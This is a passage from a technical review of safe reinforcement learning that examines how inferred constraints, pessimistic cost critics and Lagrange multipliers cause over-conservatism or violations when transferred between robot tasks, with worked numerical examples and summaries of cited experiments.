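Constraints inferred from demonstrations often lack this advantage because, as the first section explained, they tend to cover states in which failure has become inevitable. For example, a car that is five metres from a wall and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is going no faster than about 7 metres per second. A car that brakes twice as hard can stop from 10 metres per second. A constraint inferred from the first car forbids the second to go faster than 7, which is 29% below the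 speed at which it could still stop.

The problem may even have no solution. A car that starts eight metres from the wall at 10 metres per second can stop in five metres with the stronger brakes, but it is already inside the forbidden set for the weaker brakes, which need ten. Qadri and colleagues note this possibility but assume that some permitted policy exists.

Transferring the label in the opposite direction doesn't reduce reward. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint inferred from a perfectly agile robot, which can avoid any failure until the moment it happens, doesn't make a clumsier robot over-conservative. The clumsier robot has to work out its own braking distance, but the constraint doesn't forbid any move it could safely make.

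They also list transfer from a moderately agile robot to a clumsy one as over-conservative, but this seems to conflict with their own lemma. Their robots differ only in how fast they can move and turn, so the more agile one can copy anything the clumsy one does. From any state where the clumsy robot can avoid crashing, the agile robot can too. The inherited constraint forbids only states from which the agile robot is bound to crash, so it rules out nothing the clumsy robot could safely do. If this is right, an exact constraint of this kind causes over-conservatism only when it is transferred to a more agile robot.

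These conclusions about transfer come from mathematical analysis. The accompanying experiments, in which two simulated cars steered around a round obstacle, tested whether the inferred constraint resembles the set of states from which failure is inevitable. The constraint approximately resembled this set, which was larger for the less agile car. The experiments did not measure how much reward a car loses when it uses the other car's constraint.

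Qadri and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, inferring one constraint from each of several bodies or environments and forbidding only what every constraint forbids. A state where a slow car is bound to fail but a fast one is not would then be allowed. A related idea has more support for rewards. Earlier work proved that a reward inferred from demonstrations can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs with a method that chooses which dynamics to demonstrate next, so that fewer demonstrations are needed.

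Varied tasks help too, but a learner probably won't recover the exact constraint. Kim and colleagues give a condition for exact recovery that requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Even a grid of 100 squares with four moves would need 400 policies.

### Transfer tests of inferred constraints

The clearest measured case of an over-broad label comes from Anwar and colleagues. In the source task, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and the true constraint forbade it to go more than three units backwards. The researchers inferred this constraint in three ways:

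- Their own method trains a classifier and adds a term that favours forbidding as little as possible.
- A plain classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's trajectories from those of an agent that ignores the constraint.
- The third method adapts a well-known imitation-learning algorithm, GAIL.

They then gave each inferred constraint to two new agents. One was Point, a simpler robot with a different reward, which it earned by circling the origin, and the other was Ant with two legs disabled. Both trained with the same constrained algorithm, and the results are averages over five seeds.

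Both agents earned as much reward as an expert under the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' own method. Under either of the other two constraints, they had zero cost but earned less reward than an agent that had no information about the constraint, even though a violation ended that agent's episodes. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these two constraints forbid too many state-action pairs.

This evidence is stronger than the cube result because the agents differed only in their constraint model, and the results with the better model show that a higher reward was possible. The GAIL-based constraint had performed as well as the researchers' own in the source task, so good results there evidently don't show that a constraint is narrow enough to reuse.

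The test was fairly easy, though. The true constraint was a straight line across the floor, and for Point the researchers had retrained the models on position alone, because Point lacks the rest of Ant's body. A model trained only on position can't learn a rule about how Ant's legs move. Many real constraints, such as limits on how hard to grip a plate, depend on the details that this retraining leaves out.

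Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to environments with random outcomes and also evaluate the learned cost function on other agents with different rewards. Benchmarks have focused less on transfer. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists four research questions, about demonstrations that violate the constraints, random environments, multiple constraints, and recovery of the least restrictive constraint that fits. The last is relevant to over-conservatism, but none of the four covers transfer to a new task.

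Inferred constraints can also fail by forbidding too little. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints that unfold over time, such as keeping a peg in stable contact with a surface, and tests them in new environments. The baseline methods had violation rates above 85.9%, with a single exception in one task. Loosening every transferred constraint to avoid over-conservatism would have made agents using the baselines even less safe.

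### Transfer tests of instincts and action priors

Some methods transfer a learned habit of avoidance instead of an explicit constraint. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) train a second network, the instinct, that can override the main policy. At each step, the instinct outputs its own action and a number m between 0 and 1. The robot executes m times the policy's action plus (1 − m) times the instinct's, so a lower m gives the instinct more control.

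The instinct learns alongside a fixed policy that heads for a goal and ignores hazards. Its reward is the policy's progress towards the goal multiplied by m, so it loses reward whenever it interferes unnecessarily. A collision multiplies the reward by −99. Grbic and Risi had to tune this penalty because an overly restrictive instinct would stop the policy from learning anything.

They then transferred the instinct from a goal-reaching task to two other tasks that used the same simulated robot but had new goals and hazard layouts. They assumed that hazards look the same in every task. The comparison agents had no instinct and started either from scratch or from a policy pre-trained on the first task.

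In the first new task, pressing buttons, the instinct greatly reduced collisions. The median training run had 608 collisions, or about one per hundred episodes. The final agent moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward than the comparison agents. Grbic and Risi suggest that some dips in reward during training occurred because the agent could not move when hazards blocked its path to the button. In the second task, pushing a box, the median reward was similar with and without the instinct, although the pre-trained agent did better in some episodes.

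It is hard to tell whether the small loss on the buttons reflects over-conservatism. The final scores left out any penalty for hazards, so an agent that drove straight through one kept its full reward. Some of the loss may therefore come from going around hazards, as a safe agent should. The blocked paths look more like over-conservatism, but only if a safe way through existed.

*Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), takes a milder approach that restricts only exploration. The method uses several solved tasks in the same environment to identify actions that were much worse than the best available action in all of them. It then uses these actions to learn a prior, a function that scores every action. When the agent explores, 95% of the time it rejects any action that scores below the average for that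 state and draws another.

This rule can flag harmless actions for two reasons. First, in any state where the scores differ, at least one action scores below average, whether or not it is dangerous. Second, the scores come from task reward, so a step that leads away from every known goal can score as low as a step into a wall. In the researchers' grid world, most of the flagged actions were collisions, but not all.

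The agent can still try a wrongly flagged action because it explores freely 5% of the time. It tries the action about a twentieth as often as it otherwise would, so a useful discovery takes longer but remains possible. Karimpanal and colleagues likewise say that false alarms simply slow learning, while missed dangers cause accidents.

When only the goal changed, the learner had fewer collisions and higher reward with the prior than without it. The grid-world experiment also included an older method that uses a known safe policy to help choose actions. This method started slightly better than the learner with the prior but then hardly improved, which the researchers attributed to a very conservative policy.

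Karimpanal and colleagues also moved the prior to four altered maps, where different walls changed the dynamics. Using it as the starting point for learning a new prior reduced the initial error on the three maps with obstacles added or removed. It slightly increased the initial error on the fourth, where most obstacles had shifted two squares up and two to the right. They conclude that the prior is "not transferable in general". They measured only the prior's error on these maps, not how much reward an agent would lose by exploring with the old prior.

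## Why pessimistic cost estimates compound

Unlike a wrong label in a constraint model, an error in a cost critic spreads to earlier steps, because the critic learns each prediction partly from its own prediction about the next step.

### A small error at every step

Suppose that whenever the robot trains its cost critic, the right side of the Bellman equation is too high by a fixed amount b. The critic then settles on values Q̂_c that satisfy:

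Q̂_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + b + γ · E[Q̂_c(s′,a′)]

Subtracting the correct equation leaves an equation for the error e = Q̂_c − Q_c:

e(s,a) = b + γ · E[e(s′,a′)]

The true costs cancel, and the error e is the same for every state and action. Since e = b + γe, the error is b/(1−γ). With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is 10, so the critic predicts ten broken plates for a robot that never breaks any.

The error builds up gradually. If the critic starts out accurate, it is off by 0.1 after one full round of updates, by about 1 after ten rounds and by 6.3 after a hundred. Short episodes also limit the error because it can only accumulate over the remaining steps, reaching about 1.8 when 20 are left.

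If b varies, the overestimates the policy encounters add up like real costs, and the error is their discounted sum. An overestimate on an action the policy never takes therefore doesn't spread. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that overestimates spread only to a limited extent because the policy tends to avoid actions with large predicted costs. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), an offline method that deliberately raises the predicted cost of unsafe and out-of-distribution actions, relies on the same avoidance to produce cautious policies. But the avoided action keeps its own overestimate, which is enough to keep the policy avoiding it.

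A constant error also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. If every predicted cost is 10 too high, the safest action still has the lowest predicted cost, and for a fixed λ the policy behaves as before. The error does harm when an algorithm compares a prediction with an absolute number, such as the threshold of a mask or the cost limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with reward estimates, which can be far off and still useful as long as their order is right. In the kitchen, the limit is 0.1 plates, so a critic that adds 10 puts every policy over it. An algorithm that takes the cost from the critic instead of counting broken plates would then keep raising λ.

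### Why a failure probability saturates

A safety critic predicts a probability, so its error can't exceed 1. If its output is capped at 1, a constant overestimate of b per step pushes it to 1 for every state and action once b reaches 1−γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.01 per step is enough.

Once the critic's risk estimates saturate at 1, it no longer distinguishes between actions. Suppose a careful grip has a true risk of 0.02 and a wild swing has a true risk of 0.6. An uncapped critic that overestimates both by 10 rates them at 10.02 and 10.6, so the robot can still pick the grip. A saturated critic rates both at 1, so a fallback rule that takes the action with the lowest predicted risk chooses more or less at random.

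A shorter horizon keeps the estimates from saturating, but the mask can still block every action. With Srinivasan and colleagues' default discount of 0.7, a constant overestimate of 0.03 adds 0.1, which equals their default threshold. Any larger overestimate would make the mask reject all actions, including safe ones.

### Overestimating on purpose

Some algorithms overestimate cost by design. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic by minimising:

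ψ · (E_data[Q_c(s,a)] − E_policy[Q_c(s,a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q_c(s,a) − target)²]

The last term is the usual squared Bellman error. The first average is over recorded actions, and the second is over the actions the current policy would take in the same states. Minimising the expression lowers the predicted risk of the recorded actions and raises the predicted risk of the policy's actions. The weight ψ controls the strength of both effects.

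For a critic stored as a table, setting the derivative to zero shows what this adds to each target:

b(s,a) = ψ · (π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1)

Here π_data(a|s) is the fraction of the time that action a follows state s in the record. If the policy chooses an action 30% of the time and the record contains it 10% of the time, the surcharge is 2ψ. The surcharge is zero for an action that the policy chooses exactly as often as the record does, and negative for one that it chooses less often. The average surcharge over the policy's own actions is never negative. The surcharge is largest where the policy departs most from past behaviour, and a new goal usually requires such departures.

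The factor 1/(1−γ) appears again in the safety guarantee. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write χ for the permitted probability of failure and Δ for the average overestimate of an action's extra risk compared with the policy's usual behaviour. Their upper bound on failures contains the term −Δ/(1−γ), so overestimating risk tightens the guarantee, but it affects reward as a stricter limit on failures would. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the value in their main experiments, an overestimate of 0.0001 removes a third of the permitted risk, and 0.0003 removes all of it.

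During exploration, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy, looking for one whose predicted risk is below a threshold ε = (1−γ)(χ − recent failure rate). With the same numbers, ε is at most 0.0003. If the recent failure rate exceeds χ, ε is negative and no action can pass, so the agent takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

Despite this pessimism, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report rewards comparable to or better than those of an unconstrained learner, with far fewer failures, in simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks with four seeds each. Stricter values of χ slowed the growth of reward. Each agent trained on a single task and kept retraining its critic on new data, so the data could come to reflect the current policy and the critic's overestimates could shrink. This correction stops if an engineer freezes the critic and moves it to another task.

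*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* later tested the same algorithm in two simulated navigation tasks, again without transfer. It reports that the algorithm kept its costs down but performed conservatively, and that another off-policy method learned considerably faster.

### Several critics, and old data

Engineers often train two critics from different random starting points and use the more cautious prediction, which is the lower one for reward and the higher one for cost. If two critics have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the higher prediction exceeds the truth by 0.56σ on average, even though neither critic is biased. With five critics, the excess is 1.16σ. If σ is 0.2, taking the maximum of two critics gives b of about 0.11, and using that maximum in every Bellman target adds about 11 to the cost estimate at γ = 0.99. Real critics trained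 on the same data share many of their errors, which makes the excess smaller.

Wu and colleagues use a more flexible estimate, the mean of several cost critics plus k times their standard deviation, which equals the maximum when there are two critics and k = 1. They put this higher estimate into the policy's objective. An increase that enters only there counts once and does not compound, but they note that it still shrinks the set of policies the learner will accept. In their simulated tasks, larger values of k generally lowered cost, but values that were too large limited reward.

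In Wu and colleagues' method, the surcharge shrinks as the critics' estimates converge, and a stabilising term in the objective keeps the policy near one good solution while the data accumulate. A new task would presumably make the surcharge grow again, because critics that gave similar estimates for a crowded counter may give different ones for an empty counter they were not trained on. The surcharge would then grow where the robot most needs to explore.

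Old data can also be an unintended source of pessimism. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that the record may include early, reckless behaviour. In that case, b is the gap between the cost of the old policy's next action and the cost of the current policy's. Suppose a tenth of the recorded next actions come from a reckless policy, and each adds 0.5 to the expected cost. If the critic takes its next actions from the record, b is about 0.05 and the compounded error is about 5.

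Old data can still be useful in some roles, though. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* trains a model to estimate how many steps separate a state from danger, and gives the agent this estimate as an extra input. The estimate doesn't restrict the agent's actions, and the agent can learn to discount it. A version trained on a wide range of past policies did better than one trained only on the current policy.

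### Penalties on unfamiliar actions

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the offline method behind most of the warm-start results described earlier, comes from Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Its cost critic minimises:

E_data[(Q_c(s,a) − target)²] − ψ · E_unfamiliar[Q_c(s,a)]

CPQ finds unfamiliar actions by training a network to compress recorded actions into short codes. It then draws actions from the current policy and treats those with unusual codes as out-of-distribution. The weight ψ rises until the average predicted cost of these actions reaches one and a half times the cost limit.

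Xu and colleagues prove that the method raises each of the critic's targets by (ψ/2) · ν(a|s)/π_data(a|s), where ν is the rate at which it picks the action as unfamiliar. The increases are larger for actions that are rarer in the data, and they accumulate along the policy's path. If the ratio is the same everywhere, each target rises by a constant b and the total is b/(1−γ).

They call the resulting critic "distorted" and describe how high values spread to ordinary actions near the edge of the data. The method also sometimes mistakes a familiar action for an unfamiliar one. Xu and colleagues say this is why their trained policies sometimes stayed below the cost limit. In those experiments, simulated robots learned to run while limiting the torque on their joints, and the task did not change.

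In the CPQ paper's preliminary experiments, the distorted critic did not work well in the standard Lagrangian update, where the policy is trained to maximize Q − λQ_c, so CPQ never uses it that way. But in Chen and colleagues' warm start, the online learner uses the critic it inherits in this same update.

Chen and colleagues add that most recorded steps in their logs have zero cost. The critic consequently predicts very low costs for familiar actions. These predictions may well be accurate, but they widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar actions. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 30 for an unfamiliar action and 1 for a familiar one. At λ = 0.5, the unfamiliar action's expected reward must be more than 14.5 higher for the policy to choose it. If the familiar action's predicted cost were 15, that threshold would be only 7.5. The torque experiments don't have this pattern because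 almost any movement in them has a cost.

### How predicted cost lowers predicted reward

CPQ's policy maximises reward over actions whose predicted cost is within the limit, so the cost critic has to influence the reward critic too. It does so through this target:

r(s,a) + γ · E[1{Q_c(s′,a′) ≤ d} · Q(s′,a′)]

The factor 1{…} is 1 if the next action's predicted cost is within the limit d and 0 otherwise. If the predicted cost exceeds d at even one step, the estimate leaves out all the reward that would have followed, as if the episode had ended there.

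Small error rates in the cost critic greatly lower the reward critic's estimates. A robot that earns 1 point per step indefinitely has a true value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the cost critic wrongly flags 1% of the actions the policy takes, the reward critic's estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If the cost critic wrongly flags 10%, the estimate falls to about 9.

These figures overstate the effect somewhat. CPQ also trains the policy to avoid flagged actions, so their share should fall as the policy learns. The figures also depend on Xu and colleagues' assumption that rewards are never negative. Where rewards are negative, setting the future value to zero makes a flagged action look better than it is.

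This pessimism worked well offline, where avoiding unfamiliar actions makes sense because the learner can't test them. CPQ met the constraint and earned more reward than the other offline methods that Xu and colleagues tested. The pessimism becomes a problem when the same critics are used online, because it has already lowered the reward critic's estimates and replacing the cost critic doesn't restore them. This may be why repairing the reward critic mattered so much in BallCircle.

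### Why the error survives

An agent that avoids an action because its critic overestimates the harm collects no data that could correct the estimate. If the agent tried the action and the predicted harm didn't happen, the estimate should come down.

Suppose a kitchen robot faces many new actions, each with a true risk of 0.05, and rejects any with a predicted risk above 0.1. Its prediction errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, so it wrongly rejects about one in six of these actions. The robot tries the others, learns that their risk is 0.05, and corrects both its overestimates and its underestimates. It never tries the rejected actions, so their average predicted risk stays at about 0.13. The remaining errors are therefore all overestimates, even though the original predictions were unbiased.

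The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described this bias in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. They were studying how people and firms learn from experience, but the same reasoning applies to any learner that stops sampling whatever has gone badly.

In practice, pessimistic cost estimates can usually still be corrected to some extent. A neural network generalises, so data on a permitted action can also lower the estimate for a similar forbidden one. A finite penalty makes an action rare without ruling it out, and random exploration will occasionally try it. A frozen critic is the worst case because no amount of data changes it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* offers some evidence on frozen components in a transfer from pressing buttons to reaching goals.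 When the policy started from scratch, a frozen safety model from the first task sped up learning, but the agent ended with less reward than one that trained its safety model on the second task. The researchers attribute this to a different distribution of hazards. They did not measure whether the frozen model overstated or understated the danger.

The same paper describes a small experiment in which an agent gets stuck. In Island Navigation, a grid world, an agent has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. Entering it brings a penalty and ends the episode. The researchers built four versions with different starts, goals and shorelines, chose one at random for each episode, and showed the agent an image of the whole grid. They compared a standard reward-learning agent with an otherwise identical one that also received the distance from its square to the nearest water.

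The first agent explored at first, then largely stopped. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near its start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. This avoided the penalty but kept it from reaching the goal consistently. Its value estimates were low across the whole island, even well away from the water. The second agent learned low values beside the water and high values inland, explored more of the island and found the best route.

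Both agents received the same kind of penalty, so early penalties alone did not cause the paralysis. The first agent also couldn't distinguish the squares that warranted low values from those that didn't. This failure resembles that of a saturated safety critic, although this agent had an ordinary reward critic and no separate cost estimate. The experiment also involved no transfer, so it shows only that learned pessimism can sustain itself within one task.

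### When critics are too optimistic

Critics can also underestimate costs, and researchers have measured this bias more often. Suppose five actions each have a true cost of 0.3, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If a policy picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, that prediction will be about 0.18 on average, because the policy selects the action whose cost the critic underestimates most. When that prediction feeds into the next Bellman target, b is negative and the underestimate compounds in the same way.

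Wu and colleagues compared a standard off-policy learner's predictions with the average cost of 100 test episodes and found that it severely underestimated cost and often violated the limit. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 episodes and found that two other algorithms, which learn mainly from the current policy's data, also consistently underestimated cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still treat underestimation as a main reason why off-policy methods break their limits. Their cost critics predict a range of possible outcomes, and the method discards the lowest ones before it computes a target. In all three studies, each agent was tested on the same simulated task it had trained on.

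Adding a constant to every cost estimate is a poor remedy. Gao and colleagues' method adds cost only near states recorded as unsafe, and adds less when predictions exceed measured costs. When they replaced this adjustment with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell. A larger constant did not reliably improve safety either, since violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3.

These measurements seem to contradict the hot stove argument that overestimates survive, but both can be right because they concern different actions. Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues compared predictions with what happened when the agent followed its current policy. The overestimates that survive are for actions this policy avoids, so such a test can't detect them. A critic may well underestimate costs along the agent's usual path and overestimate them elsewhere. An engineer who tests it only along that path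 might decide to raise all its cost estimates, which would make the avoided actions look even worse.

Whether overestimates or underestimates of cost matter more depends a good deal on λ. Wu and colleagues derive the underestimate for λ above zero, when training pushes the policy toward actions with low predicted cost. In a warm start that stays well under the limit, λ is near zero, so this selection produces little optimism to offset the critics' pessimism from offline training. Once the agent exceeds the limit and λ rises, training begins to favor actions with low predicted cost, and underestimates become the greater concern.

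It also matters whether the critic is still learning. If it is, the agent corrects underestimated costs by trying those actions, though Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest that a changing policy finds new underestimates about as fast. If the critic is frozen, both kinds of error persist, so the agent keeps avoiding actions whose costs are overestimated and keeps returning to those whose costs are underestimated. It can therefore be overcautious and prone to accidents in the same task.

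A surcharge tuned well for the source task may therefore be wrong for the target task. In the example with five actions, selection lowers each target by about 0.12, and adding 0.12 restores the balance. If the robot moves to a kitchen with so few plates that λ falls to zero, the selection stops but the surcharge continues, and at γ = 0.99 the critic's estimates end up about 12 plates too high. None of these experiments transferred such a critic to a new task, so how often this happens is unknown.

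## Lagrange multipliers that do not fit the new task

The multiplier λ sets the weight of predicted cost relative to reward. A value that was right in the source task can be far too high or too low in the target task, even if every cost prediction is accurate.

### What the optimal multiplier measures

Let R*(d) be the highest reward any policy can earn within the cost limit d. If some policy stays under the limit, a duality result that Feng and colleagues also rely on gives:

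R*(d) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of (R(π) − λC(π)) + λd ]

For a fixed λ, the expression in brackets is a straight line in d with slope λ, and R*(d) is the height of the lowest such line at d. The slope of R*(d) is therefore the optimal multiplier, λ*, which is the extra reward per unit of extra cost allowed when the limit rises slightly. The lowest of a set of lines can only get flatter as d grows, so a looser limit never raises λ*.

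Suppose a robot that clears tables can speed up in two ways. Stacking plates delivers 10 extra plates for each one it breaks, and the robot can break at most 0.3 plates per session this way. Hurrying delivers only 2 extra plates for each one broken, and can break up to 0.5 more. With a limit of 0.1, the robot should spend its whole allowance on stacking, so λ* is 10. Each row below changes one thing:

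| Change from the source task | λ* |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A delivered plate earns 0.1 points instead of 1 | 1 |
| The sensor counts each breakage five times | 2 |
| The limit rises to 0.5 | 2 |
| The limit rises to 1 | 0 |
| Better grips cut breakage by half | 20 |
| Better grips cut breakage by three quarters | 8 |
| Better grips cut breakage by nine tenths | 0 |

The last three rows show that even the direction in which the multiplier changes is hard to guess. When breakage falls by half, each unit of allowance permits twice as much stacking, so the multiplier doubles. When breakage falls further, the robot can stack without restriction and still have allowance left for hurrying, where it is worth less. Eventually the robot can do both freely and the limit no longer matters.

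If the robot keeps λ = 10 after the reward per plate falls to 0.1, neither shortcut seems worthwhile, so it breaks nothing but gives up one extra plate per session that the limit would have allowed. If it keeps λ = 10 after breakage falls by half, the penalty is too small to discourage stacking, so the robot stacks as much as possible and breaks 0.15 plates, which is over the limit. An inherited multiplier can therefore cause either over-conservatism or violations.

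Reward scale is the easiest of these changes to correct. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that if every reward is multiplied by ρ, the starting value of λ, the step sizes of its update and λ* must all be multiplied by ρ too. They trained a simulated robot with its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, and learning differed greatly between the three. When they rescaled the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part, learning became nearly identical across all three scales.

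With this rescaling, λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence on the update, so an old value keeps its meaning when the units of reward change. But the rescaling doesn't make the old value optimal under a new cost limit or new dynamics. The experiment also trained each robot from scratch, without transferring a multiplier.

### A multiplier of 1500 where 0.65 was enough

The largest reported mismatch comes from Chen and colleagues' BallCircle experiments. Offline training with BEAR-lag ended with λ at about 1500, but the online learner needed a λ of only about 0.65 in the same task.

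The paper does not explain why the offline value of λ was so high. One possible reason is that BEAR keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If the estimated cost is above the limit and the policy can't move far enough from that behaviour to lower the cost, λ keeps rising with little effect.

At λ = 1500, an action that adds 0.01 to the predicted cost must also add 15 points to the predicted reward to be worth taking. The best BallCircle agent earned about 3 points per step, so it would take about five steps to earn that much. At λ = 0.65, the action would need to add only 0.0065 points.

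A large λ also reduces the influence of reward during training. Stooke and colleagues keep policy updates a steady size by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ, which gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ). That weight is about 61% at λ = 0.65 and less than 0.1% at λ = 1500. At the larger value, the agent would learn almost exclusively to avoid cost and would have little reason to explore.

If λ is too small, the agent initially gives little weight to cost. Chen and colleagues tested this in BallCircle and CarRun after repairing the transferred critics. They started λ either at zero or at an experimentally chosen value, 0.65 in BallCircle and 0.5 in CarRun, and then used the standard update. The nonzero starting values kept cost under control, while starting from zero led to significant constraint violations and slower learning.

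The standard update may have been too slow. At the listed multiplier learning rate of 0.0001, a policy with a cost of 40 against the limit of 20 raises λ by 0.002 per update, so λ would need 325 of the BallCircle run's 500 updates to reach 0.65.

This comparison measures only the harm of starting too low. The harm of starting at 1500 remains a prediction, because Chen and colleagues took the gap as a reason not to reuse the offline value. They could choose good starting values only because they had already experimented on the target task, and they note that no theory reliably predicts such values.

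### Why λ rises faster than it falls

An inherited λ that is too high should eventually correct itself, because the standard update adds α(C − d) to λ, where α is the step size, and this is negative whenever cost is below the limit. Cost can't be negative, so the most that λ can fall in one update is αd, when C = 0. Its rise grows with the violation. Falling from a starting value λ₀ to λ* therefore takes at least this many updates:

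(λ₀ − λ*) / (αd)

With a step size of 0.01 and a cost limit of 20, both chosen for this example, λ falls by at most 0.2 per update. It therefore needs about 7,500 updates to fall from 1500 to 0.65, even if the agent never incurs any cost. By contrast, a policy with a cost of 40 raises λ from zero to 0.65 in four updates. With Chen and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0001, the fall from 1500 to 0.65 would take about 750,000 updates.

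λ falls even more slowly when the agent isn't perfectly safe. At a cost of 15, it falls only a quarter as fast as at a cost of zero. A stricter limit also slows the fall. Under a limit of zero, λ can never fall, so an agent that inherits too high a multiplier keeps it permanently, however safely it behaves.

This asymmetry is one reason to start λ too low when violations do little harm, as in a simulator. The agent will commit some violations, but λ soon corrects itself. Starting too high sacrifices very little safety but may ruin the whole training run. The choice is harder with a real robot and expensive plates.

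A larger step size makes λ fall faster, but it can also reduce reward. Stooke and colleagues compared step sizes of 0.001 and 0.1 on a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons. The larger step size controlled cost quickly but made λ swing between extremes, and the robot ended up with less reward.

### Controlling λ with recent costs

Stooke and colleagues treat the choice of λ as a control problem, like keeping an oven at a set temperature. The standard update corresponds to integral control, which responds to the running total of past errors. Integral control tends to oscillate because λ keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The high λ then pushes cost well below the limit, and the agent is overcautious until λ falls again. A learner can therefore become over-conservative repeatedly even without transfer.

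Their remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds two terms to the integral:

λ = max(0, K_P·(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, C − C_previous))

Here, I is the running total of C − d, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero, and the three K values set the strengths of the terms. The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears when cost falls to the limit. The derivative term raises λ when cost is increasing, even before cost exceeds the limit, and ignores decreases. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard update.

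In simulated navigation tasks with several robots, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations over a wide range of step sizes while keeping reward relatively high. The derivative term prevented cost from overshooting the limit. These results show that PID control tracks a limit well, but all the agents trained from scratch with I starting at zero, so the experiments don't test whether PID control can get rid of an inherited multiplier.

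The formula suggests that it can do so only in part. The proportional and derivative terms depend on current and recent costs, so only the integral term carries anything over from the source task. While the agent incurs no cost, the proportional term immediately lowers λ by K_P·d, which can cancel a small inherited excess. But this reduction shrinks as the cost rises toward the limit, where it is zero. The agent can settle at the limit only when the integral term alone equals λ*, so that term must still fall until the inherited excess is gone.

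#### Adaptive gains

Chen and colleagues adapt this controller to offline-to-online training. At each update t, with episode cost C_t, they compute:

I_t = max(0, I_{t−1} + K_I·(C_t − d))

λ_t = max(0, K_P·E_t + I_t + K_D·D_t)

E_t is a smoothed average of recent violations, and D_t is the rise in smoothed cost over a short window, or zero if cost has fallen. The strength of each term, called its gain, also changes during training. With C̄ as the average and σ as the standard deviation of recent smoothed costs, the gains change as follows:

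K_P ← K_P·(1 + 0.05·(C̄ − d)/C̄), and likewise for K_I

K_D ← K_D·(1 + 0.05·σ/C̄)

K_P and K_I grow when cost is above the limit, which makes the controller react more strongly. They shrink when cost is below the limit, which is meant to avoid overreaction near the limit. Each gain stays between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value.

This adjustment works in the wrong direction when an inherited multiplier is too high, because it slows the multiplier's decline. Suppose the limit is 20 and an overcautious agent has an average cost of 1. The formula multiplies K_I by 0.05, so K_I drops to its minimum in a single update, and the integral then shrinks ten times more slowly than with a fixed gain. With the initial K_I of 0.00001 that Chen and colleagues list, an inherited excess of 0.1 would last at least 5,000 updates, compared with 500 under the fixed gain.

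The method therefore depends on not inheriting the integral. If I starts at zero, the old multiplier is gone, and the controller must raise λ to a suitable new value before the agent causes too many violations. Chen and colleagues similarly describe the aim as adapting λ quickly instead of finding the best initial value.

Their ablation supports both the controller and the adaptive gains, again with the task unchanged. All three variants started from repaired critics:

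- With the standard update, learning was much slower and cost took much longer to come down.
- With fixed PID gains, the average cost was close to the limit, but individual costs fluctuated and often exceeded it substantially.
- With adaptive gains, learning was fastest and most stable.

Varying the three adaptation rates between 0.01 and 0.5 barely changed the final results, and all the environments used the same controller settings. Initial gains from a published software library worked much worse, although adapting them recovered some of the lost performance. In AntRun, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, fine-tuning hardly improved reward or cost. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent explored too little there, which a better λ alone might not fix.

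If the controller is reused in a further task, it could also react too strongly to any rise in cost. K_D can only increase under its formula, so a volatile source task would leave it too high. Chen and colleagues propose studying ways to reset K_D when the environment changes.

### Solving for λ again in the new task

If an engineer can predict how the old policies will perform in the target task, they can calculate a new λ before training begins. Feng and colleagues do this with successor features, which predict how much of each relevant quantity a policy will encounter.

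For example, suppose the successor features predict that a table-clearing policy will deliver 6 plates, break 0.3 and open 2 drawers, ignoring discounting. If a new task pays 2 points per opened drawer and nothing for plates, this policy is worth 4 points and still breaks 0.3 plates. These values can be calculated without running the policy in the new task. This requires the reward and the constraint to be weighted sums of the chosen features and the dynamics to stay the same.

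Feng and colleagues then calculate λ in a loop, described here in terms of cost although they use a safety score:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Find the old policy with the highest value of R − λC in the new task.
3. Raise λ if that policy's cost exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

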